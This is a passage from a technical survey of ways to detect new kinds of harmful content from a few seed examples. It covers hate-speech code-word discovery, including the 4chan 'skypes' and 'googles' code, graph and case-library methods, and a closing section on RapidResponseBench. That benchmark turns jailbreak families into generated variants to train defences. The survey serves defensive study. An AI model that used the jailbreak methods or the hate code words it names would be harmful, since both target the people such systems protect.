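Taylor and colleagues trained two kinds of word vector on the community's text. They trained the first with fastText, a program that learns from the words surrounding each word, so words on the same topic end up close together. They trained the second on grammatical relations, such as which verb a noun is the object of. This places words close together if they play the same role in a sentence, even if they never appear near each other.

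In the community's tweets, the two kinds of vector give different neighbours for "skypes", which some users wrote in place of "Jews". Its neighbours by topic included "chat" and "dropbox". Its neighbours by grammatical role included "facebook" but also "cockroaches" and "animals", because people used "skypes" in sentences where others would name a group they despised. In ordinary tweets, both kinds of vector put "skypes" among other messaging services.

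#### Ranking and filtering

The seeds for the word graph came from Hatebase, an online list of hate terms. The program linked each seed to its three nearest neighbours by grammatical role, then did the same for those neighbours. It gave a link from word v₁ to word v₂ the weight

$$\log(\text{freq}(v_1))\times\text{boost}(v_1)+\cos(v_1,v_2)$$

where freq is how often v₁ occurs and boost is the number of seeds that have v₁ among their 20 nearest neighbours. If that number is 0, only the cosine remains. Taylor and colleagues then ran PageRank with d = 0.85. They relied on the extra weight, not on jumps back to the seeds, to favour words near known hate terms.

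This weighting may not have had the effect they wanted. In the usual form of PageRank, each word divides its score among its outgoing links in proportion to their weights. Adding the same boost to every link leaving a given word therefore evens out the shares without increasing the total passed on. Two links with cosines of 0.8 and 0.4 would get 67% and 33% of the score without the boost, but 50.5% and 49.5% after adding 20 to both weights. Taylor and colleagues do not say whether they used this form.

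The program then filtered the words by frequency, keeping a word only if it appeared in a larger share of the community's texts than of the ordinary tweets. This makes sense for a word like "animals", which people outside the community use mostly for actual animals. But the filter has no minimum margin, and it probably also lets through ordinary political vocabulary, which people in such a community use more than the average Twitter user does.

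The filter left 994 words. Taylor and colleagues ran PageRank again on a graph of these words and the seeds, but passed on the words without their scores. They mention no minimum PageRank score, so the ranking may have had little influence on the result.

The last stage looked up each word's five nearest neighbours in both kinds of vector. A word became a strong candidate if it passed the frequency filter and at least one neighbour in either set was a known hate term. It became a weaker candidate if its own graph merely contained a known hate term. This stage produced 55 strong candidates and 262 weaker ones.

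#### What the annotation test measured

Nobody checked what share of those 317 candidates were code words. Taylor and colleagues instead picked ten words by hand, including an explicit slur and "water" as controls, and asked volunteers to rate texts that contained them. Each word had five texts from each of three collections: the community's texts, the ordinary tweets, and tweets found by searching for hate terms. Between 45 and 53 people responded for each collection.

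For the community's texts, the volunteers' majority ratings gave an F1 of 0.93 for hate speech, based on ten judgements, one for each word, of which nine were correct. The score for ordinary tweets was 0.86. The test supports only the claim that people can often recognise hateful use of a word without knowing the code. It does not measure the precision of the list. Some of the eight non-control words, such as "cockroaches", are also insulting enough in context that readers hardly need to know a code.

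The comparison that tested masked-word prediction on drug, weapon and sexual slang also tested this method, giving a rough idea of its precision on other topics. Of the first 100 suggestions, only 11 were on the list of drug slang, 2 on the weapons list and 3 on the list of sexual terms. The posts came from ready-made collections, so the test probably didn't use the follower graph.

### Finding the rest of a code from one word

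In late 2016, after Google announced tools to automatically moderate abusive comments, users of the forum 4chan began replacing the names of groups with harmless words, many of them the names of technology companies. "Skypes" was one of these code words. Others included "googles" for Black people and "yahoos" for Mexicans. Magu and Luo (2018), in *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, tested whether a program given only "skypes" could recover the other ten words on their list.

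They picked out by hand 850 tweets in which "skypes" had its hateful meaning, so the single seed required a lot of human labelling. They kept only nouns, reasoning that a code word replaces the name of a group. They also removed negative words, very general words such as "people", the names of individuals and words already tied to antisemitism. They did some of this pruning by hand.

Unlike the other graphs in this section, Magu and Luo's gives two words a stronger link the *less* similar their word vectors are. The vectors were trained on news articles, so they reflect a code word's ordinary meaning, which is out of place among hateful words. Magu and Luo kept a link only if the two words appeared together in at least one tweet, which left 1,129 words and 2,188 links.

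They ranked the words by eigenvector centrality, which gives a word a high score if it has strong links to other words with high scores:

$$x_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here x is the score and λ is a constant that keeps the scores from growing without limit. Unlike PageRank, the formula does not divide a word's score among its neighbours.

The simplest alternative was to rank words by how often they occurred:

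| Code word | Rank by frequency | Rank by centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | 1 |
| Skittle | 23 | 2 |
| Yahoo | 67 | 3 |
| Car salesman | 232 | 4 |
| Bing | 195 | 22 |
| Pepe | 137 | 30 |
| Butterfly | 459 | 215 |

The average improvement in this table is about 121 places, though Magu and Luo report 134. Some of the improvement may come from removing words by hand, since they do not make clear whether they counted frequencies before or after that step. Three other code words, including "fishbucket", had no vector in the news data, so the method could not find them.

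To avoid giving moderators a long ranked list, Magu and Luo also searched the graph for groups of words in which nearly every word has links to the others. They chose the group with the highest total centrality, which had ten entries: "blind", "skittle", "google", "don", "commie", "car", "salesman", "youtube", "yahoo" and "bings". If "car" and "salesman" count as one code word, the group contains five of the ten code words they were looking for.

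This is a good result from one seed, but the case was unusually favourable. People who took up the new code often used several of its words in the same tweet, perhaps to help it catch on. A code word used on its own would have no such links. The experiment also covers only one code and one seed, and the method cannot yet use a newly confirmed code word to improve the next search. In the comparison with masked-word prediction, this method did better than the other graph method.

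### Communities around each seed

LGDE, short for Local Graph-based Dictionary Expansion, addresses two weaknesses of simpler graphs. One is that some regions of a vector space are crowded and others nearly empty, so a single threshold links too many words in one region and too few in another. Schindler and colleagues correct for this with a rule that depends on the surroundings of each word. Let τ(u,v) be the distance between words u and v, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity, rescaled so that the largest distance is 1. If u_k and v_k are the k-th nearest neighbours of u and v, the program links the two words when

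$$\tau(u,v)<\sqrt{\tau(u,u_k)\,\tau(v,v_k)}$$

Suppose u and v are 0.3 apart. In a crowded region, where the k-th neighbour of each is 0.2 away, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the program does not link them. In an emptier region, where those neighbours are 0.4 away, the right-hand side is 0.4 and the program links them. A rare slang term can thus have links even if its nearest neighbours are fairly far away.

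The other weakness is that following links does not tell a program where to stop. LGDE looks for a community around each seed, a group of words that a random walker explores quickly and seldom leaves. For a group C and a walk of t steps, it calculates

$$\sigma(C,t)=\frac{\rho(C,t)+\mu(C,t)}{2}$$

and chooses the group with the highest value. Retention, ρ, is the probability that a walker who starts at a random word in C stays inside for all t steps. Mixing, μ, measures how far the walker's position after t steps has stopped depending on the starting word.

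In the chain of four words above, the group of "ganja" and "weed" has a retention of 0.8 over a single step. A walker at "ganja" always moves to "weed" and so stays in the group. A walker at "weed" moves back to "ganja" with probability 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and otherwise leaves. Retention is the average of these two probabilities, 1 and 0.6. The group of all four words has a retention of 1 because a walker cannot leave it, so retention alone would favour taking the whole vocabulary. Mixing counteracts this, because a walker needs longer to spread through a large group.

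The expanded list is the union of the communities around all the seeds. Communities can overlap, so in principle "grass" could belong to both a drug community and a gardening one. Schindler and colleagues saw some early signs that this overlap separates a word's different meanings, but did not test it.

### LGDE compared with simpler rules

In the hate-speech test on Reddit and Gab posts described earlier, LGDE was the only method of five that improved on the seeds. The table gives F1 on the quarter of the posts set aside for testing, for word vectors of three lengths:

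| Method | 50 numbers | 100 numbers | 300 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds alone | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| LGDE | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.875 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.846 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Iterative expansion | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| TextRank | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

Iterative expansion, from the IKEA method, keeps adding words whose average similarity to the seeds and the words already found passes a threshold. It did much worse than a single round of thresholding, which fits the earlier evidence that repetition carries mistakes forward. TextRank runs PageRank on a graph of words that occur next to each other, instead of using word vectors.

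The gain over the seeds is small, at most 0.019, but the words LGDE added were better indicators of hate than those thresholding added. Schindler and colleagues measured this with a likelihood ratio, the share of hateful posts containing a word divided by the share of harmless posts containing it. With the longest vectors, the median ratio was 2.66 for words that only LGDE found and 1.25 for words that only thresholding found. Thresholding could reach some of the slurs that LGDE found, but only with a long word list and a low F1. To reach one transphobic slur, it needed a cut-off of 0.485, which produced a list of 263 words and an F1 of 0.741.

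The density-corrected graph alone does not explain the improvement. When Schindler and colleagues kept the graph but replaced the random-walk communities with three other ways of finding groups, F1 with the longest vectors was 0.828, 0.852 and 0.862. The first two are lower than the score from using only the seeds.

All of these results depend on labels that most users of seed expansion would not have. Schindler and colleagues chose the number of neighbours k and the walk length t by trying many combinations on the other three-quarters of the posts, about 42,000 labelled examples (roughly 15,000 of them hateful), which would be enough to train a classifier. The best settings changed with the length of the vectors: k = 13 and t = 2 for the shortest, k = 12 and t = 5 for the middle length, and k = 19 and t = 2 for the longest. The comparison with the simpler methods is fair in that their settings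 were tuned on the same posts. But a team with five examples of a new harm would have to guess k and t.

In a second test, on newsgroup posts about computing, science and other harmless subjects, seeds that were more specific to the topic had communities of more specific words. With the longest vectors, the correlation between seed specificity and community specificity was 0.96 across 16 seeds. Specific seeds also tended to have smaller communities. A vague seed therefore gives reviewers more suggestions to read, and fewer of them are good.

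### A blind test on 4chan

Schindler and colleagues also tried LGDE on a task closer to practice, with much less labelled data. They wanted to collect 4chan posts about two conspiracy theories, the "Great Replacement" and the "New World Order". They started with 215 keywords from earlier research and downloaded 102,058 posts containing at least one of them, from 22 weeks between 2011 and 2021. They used the 109 keywords that were among the 5,000 most frequent terms in these posts as seeds.

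This time they tuned the settings on 500 posts labelled by three student assistants and allowed each method at most 150 new words. Three experts on conspiracy theories then judged all the suggestions in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. By majority vote, 30.2% of LGDE's words (at most 45) were useful for finding conspiracy-related posts, compared with 18.9% (at most 28) for thresholding. Schindler and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant.

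LGDE found more of the forum's jargon, such as "predictive programming", the idea that governments use films and books to control people. Thresholding mostly returned formal political terms like "imperialism" and "neoliberalism". LGDE's list also contained many irrelevant terms, including "hahaha", "video game" and "etc". An analyst would have to reject about seven suggestions in ten.

One of the useful finds is a real example of the calculation at the start of this section. The seed "helter skelter", which refers to an apocalyptic race war, had a similarity of 0.61 to "good goy", an antisemitic phrase. That phrase had a similarity of 0.62 to "entire population", which appears in Great Replacement posts. The direct similarity between "helter skelter" and "entire population" was only 0.50, and a threshold low enough to link them directly would have included 4,891 of the 5,000 terms.

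Schindler and colleagues then used the lists to flag posts in a separate set of 225, of which the student assistants had judged 69 to be conspiracy-related. Precision, recall and F1 are again averages over the two classes:

| List | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds alone | 0.769 | 0.559 | 0.529 |
| With thresholding | 0.595 | 0.609 | 0.558 |
| With LGDE | 0.700 | 0.621 | 0.629 |

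The improvement is five times as large as on the hate-speech posts, probably because the seeds here were much weaker. They came from published research, some were in German although the posts were in English, and 4chan users often use their own words for the same ideas. This is closer to the position of someone facing a new harm, although 109 seeds and 500 labelled posts are still far more than five examples. The set of 225 posts is also small. Every post used to build the graph contained one of the original keywords, so the search could not find jargon that never appears alongside them.

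## Searching for whole texts that resemble known cases

Unlike matching against a word list, comparing whole texts can help distinguish a threat from a news report that quotes it, and can help catch harmful requests made up of ordinary words. Reviewers keep labelled examples, both harmful and harmless, in a case library, and a program compares each new text with them. When a new kind of harm appears, reviewers add examples of it to the library, usually without retraining a model.

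### Retrieving cases and voting

The search has four steps:

1. A text-embedding model turns every labelled case into a vector, and the program stores the vectors with their labels.
2. The same model turns the new text into a vector.
3. The program retrieves the k cases nearest to the new text.
4. The labels of those cases decide the outcome by vote, or a language model reads the cases together with the new text and decides.

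The simplest vote counts labels. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, give closer cases more weight:

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar{y}_i\,s_i\Big)$$

Here s is the similarity between a case and the new text, and ȳ is 1 for a harmful case and −1 for a harmless one. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the text is classified as harmful if that value is above 0.5.

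Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, use a different rule for posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote. Each case has its own threshold τ and votes only if its similarity reaches that threshold. The number of votes for a label ℓ is therefore

$$n_\ell=\#\{\,i:\ y_i=\ell\ \text{and}\ s_i\ge\tau_i\,\}$$

The text gets the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, it gets the one whose voting cases have the higher average similarity. If no case reaches its threshold, the text goes to a human reviewer.

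As an invented example, take a news report about a bombing with these five nearest cases:

| Case | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for building a bomb | harmful | 0.86 | 0.90 | no |
| News report on another attack | harmless | 0.84 | 0.75 | yes |
| Post praising a bomber | harmful | 0.82 | 0.80 | yes |
| History of a bombing campaign | harmless | 0.79 | 0.70 | yes |
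| Threat to bomb a station | harmful | 0.75 | 0.85 | no |

A simple count classifies the report as harmful by three votes to two. The weighted vote gives the same result, since the sum is 0.86 − 0.84 + 0.82 − 0.79 + 0.75 = 0.80, and σ(0.80) is about 0.69. Applying thresholds excludes the instructions and the threat, so the report is classified as harmless by two votes to one.

The results here depend on the thresholds. Lu and colleagues try several values for each case on 5,000 labelled posts, looking for one that catches many violations and flags few harmless posts. A team with only five examples would have to guess the thresholds, as it would LGDE's settings.

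### Why topic can outweigh harm

In the example, the case closest to a harmless news report is a set of bomb-making instructions. General-purpose embeddings can produce this kind of match because they mostly reflect what a text is about. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) derives a simple version of this from a model in which every document is a mixture of topics. Each topic has a central point c in the vector space, and a document's vector is a weighted average of those points:

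$$v\approx\sum_j\theta_j\,c_j,\qquad \theta_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\theta_j=1$$

where θ is the share of the document devoted to each topic. In this model, two texts with the same mixture of topics have the same vector, even if one promotes violence and the other condemns it.

Real embeddings also carry some information about a text's attitude, but this information can be weak. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for explosives, the second for poisons and the third for whether the text gives help (1) or refuses it (−1). Bomb-making instructions have the vector (3, 0, 1), a refusal to provide them has (3, 0, −1), and a recipe for poison has (0, 3, 1). The instructions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the refusal and only 0.1 to the recipe. A search that compares texts with a library of only harmful cases would therefore tend to flag refusals. Adding an earlier refusal to the library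 as a harmless case would help, because a new refusal would be even closer to it than to the harmful cases.

The best measurement of this effect comes from a study of argument retrieval rather than harmful text. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) used embedding models to find arguments for or against a claim, with the desired side stated in each query. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the model that Lu and colleagues use, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Deleting the word that stated the side, such as "supporting", changed the query's similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average.

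Further training on pairs of opposing arguments cut the error to 2%. But on a separate set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results about the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues also tried a common remedy, reordering the results with a second model that reads the query and each result together. This reduced the error of the original embeddings only to 38.5%.

Hate-speech detection shows a similar pattern. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) describes a text-embedding classifier that tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to miss hateful tweets in discussions of the American right.

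#### Training the embedding to separate harm

Standard embeddings place two memes with the same caption but different pictures close together, even when only one is hateful. Mei and colleagues tried to fix this by training the embedding to move each meme closer to the most similar meme with the same label and further from the most similar one with the opposite label. On a standard collection of hateful memes, this raised the accuracy of the weighted vote from 73.3% to 78.3%.

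They also tested whether new cases could replace retraining. They trained the system on memes about COVID-19 and tested it on the standard collection, measuring AUC, the probability that a hateful item gets a higher score than a harmless one (50% is guessing):

| Cases in the library | Standard training | With the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 memes | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Memes from the standard collection | 54.4% | 66.6% |

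Adding new cases helped only when the system had the extra training. Even then, it scored far below the 86.7% it reached when it had also trained on the standard collection. So adding cases can only partly replace retraining, at least for memes, and it works only if the embedding already separates harmful items from harmless ones reasonably well. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) describes a later meme detector that uses the same weighted vote, but only for memes unlike those in its training data.

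### Class-RAG: giving the cases to a classifier

A language model that reads the retrieved cases could identify a text that only reports or condemns a harm, but this is not guaranteed. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models of the time often failed to distinguish using harmful words from mentioning them, and so flagged posts that quoted hateful or false claims to rebut them. Instructions explaining the distinction reduced these errors.

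*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind from Meta that checks the prompts users send to image generators. The tests use only such prompts, so the results do not cover text written by a model.

Class-RAG keeps safe and unsafe cases in separate libraries. Each case has a prompt, a label, a vector and a short explanation of the label written by a larger language model. For a new prompt, the program retrieves the two nearest safe cases and the two nearest unsafe ones. A classifier then decides, because counting the labels would always give a tie. The classifier is a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B trained further for this task. It takes the prompt and the four cases with their explanations as input and returns a probability that the prompt is unsafe.

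The boundary between safe and unsafe cases can be very fine. In one training example, the new prompt is about a surgeon whose "steady hand guides the scalpel". The nearest unsafe case is about a surgeon with a steady hand performing "delicate surgery", and the nearest safe case is about a surgeon with a confident hand performing "precise surgery". The explanation for the unsafe label, that surgery may trigger self-harm, would apply equally to the safe case.

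#### Results on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on 61,128 prompts from the CoPro dataset. To build the original library, they grouped similar prompts from the same set and kept the most central one in each group, which gave them 7,050 cases.

On CoPro's own test prompts, Class-RAG and the same language model trained without retrieval both scored 1.000 on the measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. This test therefore cannot show whether retrieving cases helped. Because some of the labels are debatable, such as the surgeon ones, the perfect scores also suggest that the models learned some pattern in the dataset, perhaps its phrasing. When the researchers altered the spelling or spacing of the prompts, Class-RAG did somewhat better than the model without retrieval.

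Two other datasets gave a more useful test. Chen and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and added up to 1,691 cases from these datasets to the library, then tested on different prompts from the same sources:

| Cases added | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.966 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.973 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.977 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.985 |

On I2P++, the first 212 cases account for more than half of the improvement. Chen and colleagues chose these cases by grouping a pool of 9,264 labelled prompts, so they represent the pool much better than the first 212 user complaints would represent a new harm. A team that has only a few early examples may therefore see less improvement.

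Results on I2P++ may also overstate the benefit. Its safe prompts are all captions of ordinary photographs, while its unsafe prompts come from a separate collection. Because the library contains cases from both sources, the classifier could score higher by matching prompts to their source, without getting any better at detecting harm.

Retrieving unsuitable cases can be worse than retrieving none. Class-RAG scored 0.377 on I2P++ with no cases, but only 0.229 with four from the original library. It retrieves four cases however distant they are. A minimum similarity, like the thresholds in CaseLaw, would exclude the most distant ones. The number of cases retrieved made less difference once the library contained suitable ones, with scores of 0.795 for two cases and 0.839 for eight.

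#### Which decisions the library can change

Chen and colleagues also swapped all the labels in the original library and removed the explanations. If the classifier had followed the cases completely, all its decisions would have changed. The decision changed to "unsafe" for 99.5% of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training.

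A company can therefore use new cases to make Class-RAG stricter, and Chen and colleagues say these changes take effect within minutes to hours. Making it more lenient is harder, which matters if the system flags too many refusals or news reports. The researchers list this as a problem for future work.

### CaseLaw: comparing extracts instead of posts

Before Lu and colleagues compare two posts, a language model called NoteCap reduces each one to a structured extract. The extract contains:

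- six to eight original sentences or phrases that seem most relevant to a possible violation;
- a summary of the main claim, 150 to 200 words long;
- the topic and a narrower subtopic;
- the type of expression, such as a complaint.

In one post, the writer describes being slapped by a man during an argument and warns readers to stay away from abusers. NoteCap puts the post under marriage and family, with domestic violence as the subtopic and complaint as the type of expression. The type of expression can help separate such a post from one that defends the violence, which may have the same topic and many of the same words.

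The program then turns the extract into a vector, retrieves the 16 nearest cases and applies the vote with thresholds. The final decision does not use a language model.

To see how much the extracts matter, Lu and colleagues compared them with two simpler options. They used the same embedding model throughout, and tested on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe RedNote posts and on CoPro's image prompts. The table gives the average of the recall for safe and unsafe texts, for which guessing would give about 50%:

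| Text turned into a vector | RedNote posts | Image prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| Summary by a language model | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Structured extract | 86.6% | 88.2% |

Comparing the original texts is not much better than guessing, which fits the evidence that general-purpose embeddings mostly reflect topic. NoteCap selects sentences for the extracts by their relevance to a violation, so part of the judgement about harm happens before the vote.

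NoteCap learned this from 100,000 annotated posts, far more than a team facing a new harm would have. An existing language model might do the job nearly as well. With the best of three general-purpose models as the extractor, precision for unsafe posts was 95.3% and recall 92.8%, compared with 96.3% and 94.9% for NoteCap. These figures are probably too high for both, because the test used the same 5,000 posts that Lu and colleagues had used to set the thresholds. When the general-purpose model processed the same posts five times, the five nearest cases changed for 7.6% of the unsafe posts and 11.6% of the safe ones, while NoteCap's never changed.

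#### After a change of policy

The main test concerned hostility between men and women, which RedNote's moderators grade at four levels of risk. Twenty moderators labelled 50,000 posts. Lu and colleagues used 40,000 as the case library and set aside 5,000 for testing. They then added exceptions to the policy, such as those for posts that give legal advice or describe one person's behaviour without generalising. The exceptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%.

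The table gives average precision and recall over the four levels. The third row is for a language model that reads retrieved cases but has had no extra training.

| Method | Updated after the change? | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | Affected cases relabelled | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | Not stated | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
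| Language model with retrieved cases | No, library frozen | 64.9% | 54.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Not stated | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

CaseLaw's lead over Class-RAG grows from about 5 points to about 17, but this may not reflect a better design. Lu and colleagues describe Class-RAG's library as editable, but they don't say in their account of the experiment or in the appendix whether they relabelled its cases or retrained its classifier.

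These scores look like what we would expect from a system that nobody updated. If 20% of the labels change and a system keeps making the same decisions, it should keep roughly four-fifths of its score, plus a little for decisions that happen to be right under the new policy. Class-RAG's score fell from 79% to 66%, and four-fifths of 79% is 63%. The language model with the frozen library also lost roughly a sixth of its score.

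The scores before the change are therefore a better basis for comparing the two designs. The scores after it show that CaseLaw can follow a new policy when moderators relabel the affected cases. Relabelling takes less effort than retraining, but about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in the library needed new labels if the changes were spread evenly over the posts. In regular use, moderators find the affected cases by similarity and keyword search and check them by hand.

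#### How many cases it needs

CaseLaw is much weaker with a small library. In the table, F1 is the average over the four risk levels, and each library has the same proportions of the four labels:

| Cases in the library | F1 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.0 |
| 5,000 | 72.3 |
| 20,000 | 78.4 |
| 40,000 | 83.8 |

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that updating a large library takes little effort. They did not test libraries smaller than 1,000 cases, so the results are not evidence that the method can learn a new harm from five or fifty examples.

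The mix of cases also matters. When the most common label in the 40,000-case library had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3, and recall for the worst-detected label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. A newly discovered harm would start as the rarest label, and the more numerous cases around it could outvote its few examples. Near-duplicates are a poor substitute for distinct cases. When three-quarters of the cases had a near-duplicate in the library, F1 was 69.5, though the library was as large as before.

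### The same cases can help one model and hurt another

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, compared the decisions of two models, Jev and Laya, on social-media posts with and without retrieved cases. For each post, the program retrieved the five most similar labelled posts. Both models read ordinary text, but they return a probability or a choice from a list instead of writing a reply.

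In three of the tests, the models judged whether a post was offensive or unsafe, and the table gives AUC. In the other three, they named the rule a post broke or decided that it broke none, and the table gives the share of correct answers. The models had the full list of rules in both conditions.

| Test | Jev alone | Jev with cases | Laya alone | Laya with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 78.9% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
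| Offensive posts (HateXplain) | 74.9% | 75.5% | 60.4% | 51.5% |
| Unsafe Bluesky posts | 90.2% | 94.0% | 65.8% | 72.3% |
| Rules of six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Rules of many Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech rules | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev improved in all six tests, most on Facebook's 41 detailed categories of hate speech. Laya improved in three and got worse in three. On the two sets of offensive posts, adding the cases made Laya flag many more posts without making it better at telling offensive posts from the rest. Its F1 on HateXplain rose from 57.3 to 59.3, while its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3%. Anyone who adds retrieval to a classifier should therefore compare results with and without it, and check other measures besides F1.

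Another test on Facebook's rules is relevant to harms that have no established name. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev the retrieved cases without the written rules and replaced the category names with arbitrary codes. It classified 52.5% of the posts correctly, compared with 50.9% with the real names. The examples alone were apparently enough to convey a category, although the model only had to choose among the categories of the retrieved cases and "no rules broken".

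That restriction becomes a problem when the nearest cases do not include the right category. In the test with many Reddit communities, at least one of the five retrieved comments broke the same rule for only 52% of civility violations and 12% of forbidden reposts. Jev named the right rule for 26.5% of all violations when it could choose only from the rules those comments broke, and for 43.9% when it was given the same comments and the community's full list of rules.

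## Generating further examples from the seeds with a language model

Methods based on word vectors, graphs and case libraries all search existing text, so if a collection contains only three examples of a new harm, they can find at most three. Variant generation avoids this limit by having a language model write more examples modelled on the seeds.

The usual procedure is:

1. Give a language model a seed and ask it to summarise what makes the seed work.
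2. Ask it to write a new text that works the same way but concerns a different subject.
3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times with different subjects.
4. Add harmless texts.
5. Train a classifier on the whole set.

Suppose the seed is a fake bank message asking for a password. The summary might be "claims to come from a trusted organisation, invents an urgent problem, and asks for secret information". The model could then write similar fake messages from a tax office or a delivery company. A word list grown from the bank message would contain terms like "account" and "card", and would probably miss the delivery company message.

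The drawback is that a generated text may not be harmful and, unlike a text found by search, may not resemble anything people write.

### Blocking an attack after one example

The main test of variant generation used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced RapidResponseBench, a benchmark that measures how well a company could block a new type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. The paper calls variant generation "proliferation".

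The attacks came from six published families. Some reword a request repeatedly, some hide it inside another task or an encoding, and some lead up to it over several turns. The harmful requests came from a standard list, so these attacks are new forms of familiar harms.

For each family of attacks, Peng and colleagues made three sets, each based on 100 different requests. The first set supplied the examples available to the defence. The second tested the defence on the same kind of attack. The third used an altered version of the attack, such as a different encoding, to imitate attackers who adapt after a company blocks their first attempt.

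The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with the guard model Llama Guard 2 checking prompts before they reached it. The generator, Llama-3.1-70B, made 1,000 attempts per family at writing a similar jailbreak for other harmful requests. Five defences then made use of the variants:

- Fine-tuning trains the guard model further on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
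- Pattern matching has a language model write text patterns that fit the variants but none of a set of harmless prompts, and blocks any prompt that fits a pattern.
- The embedding classifier turns each prompt into a text embedding and trains a simple classifier on the vectors.
- Retrieval shows the guard model the five known jailbreaks or variants most similar to the new prompt, much as Class-RAG does.
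- The defensive suffix adds a reminder of the model's principles to the end of the user's prompt.

With one observed example per attack family, fine-tuning cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same kind of attack and 93.6% on the altered versions.

Pattern matching also did well on the same kind of attack, cutting the success rate more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. This is because a pattern fits particular wording or formatting, and attackers can change both. The embedding classifier also lost much more of its effect. Retrieval kept more of its effect, and the defensive suffix sometimes worked better on the altered versions than on the originals.

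### More variants helped more than a better generator

To find out how much the variants contributed, Peng and colleagues varied the number of attempts per family from 0 to 1,000. When they had fewer variants, they repeated existing examples to keep the guard model's training set the same size, so that only the variety of the texts changed.

Fine-tuning with no variants left an average success rate of 12% over the original and altered attacks combined, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per family. More variants roughly halved the attack success rate for pattern matching and the embedding classifier. The defensive suffix did better than fine-tuning without variants, but hardly improved as variants were added.

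The choice of generator mattered less. Peng and colleagues compared models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. When the defence was fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, though some stronger generators did worse than weaker ones. The other defences gained little from a stronger generator. This may be because some capable models are also more reluctant to write jailbreaks.

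Many of the variants were poor. One that was supposed to be a jailbreak about making a bomb was a request for instructions for a household emergency alarm. One example that Peng and colleagues present as successful was supposed to be about identity theft but is about self-harm. Peng and colleagues seem to have trained on the failures too, because the training sets contained about 1,000 variants per family, the same as the number of attempts.

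Fine-tuning probably worked despite these errors because a failed variant usually keeps the form of the attack, which is mainly what the guard model had to recognise. The errors would matter more for a new category of harm, because a variant that loses its harmful content would be a harmless text mislabelled as harmful.

### Refused requests and late detection

All five defences made the systems refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. Fine-tuning caused one of the smallest increases. The researchers had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data at its original level.

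The harmless test requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and were fairly easy to classify. Peng and colleagues used only requests that had passed filters for inappropriate content, so there were probably few hard cases, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. The harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues suspect that training on the same collection explains part of the good result. A guard model trained on jailbreaks and everyday prompts might still refuse an innocent role-play request because the request is structured like an attack.

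RapidResponseBench also assumes that a company can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it, though not in time to stop it. In the experiments, another language model judges whether answers are harmful. The assumption is reasonable for jailbreaks, because the underlying harms are familiar. If the kind of harm is new, the judge may not flag the answer, and then there is no seed from which to generate further examples.

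Even when detection works, at least one attack has already succeeded. Peng and colleagues therefore think this approach suits harms where a single failure does little damage, but may not be enough on its own where one answer could do serious harm.

### Newer systems

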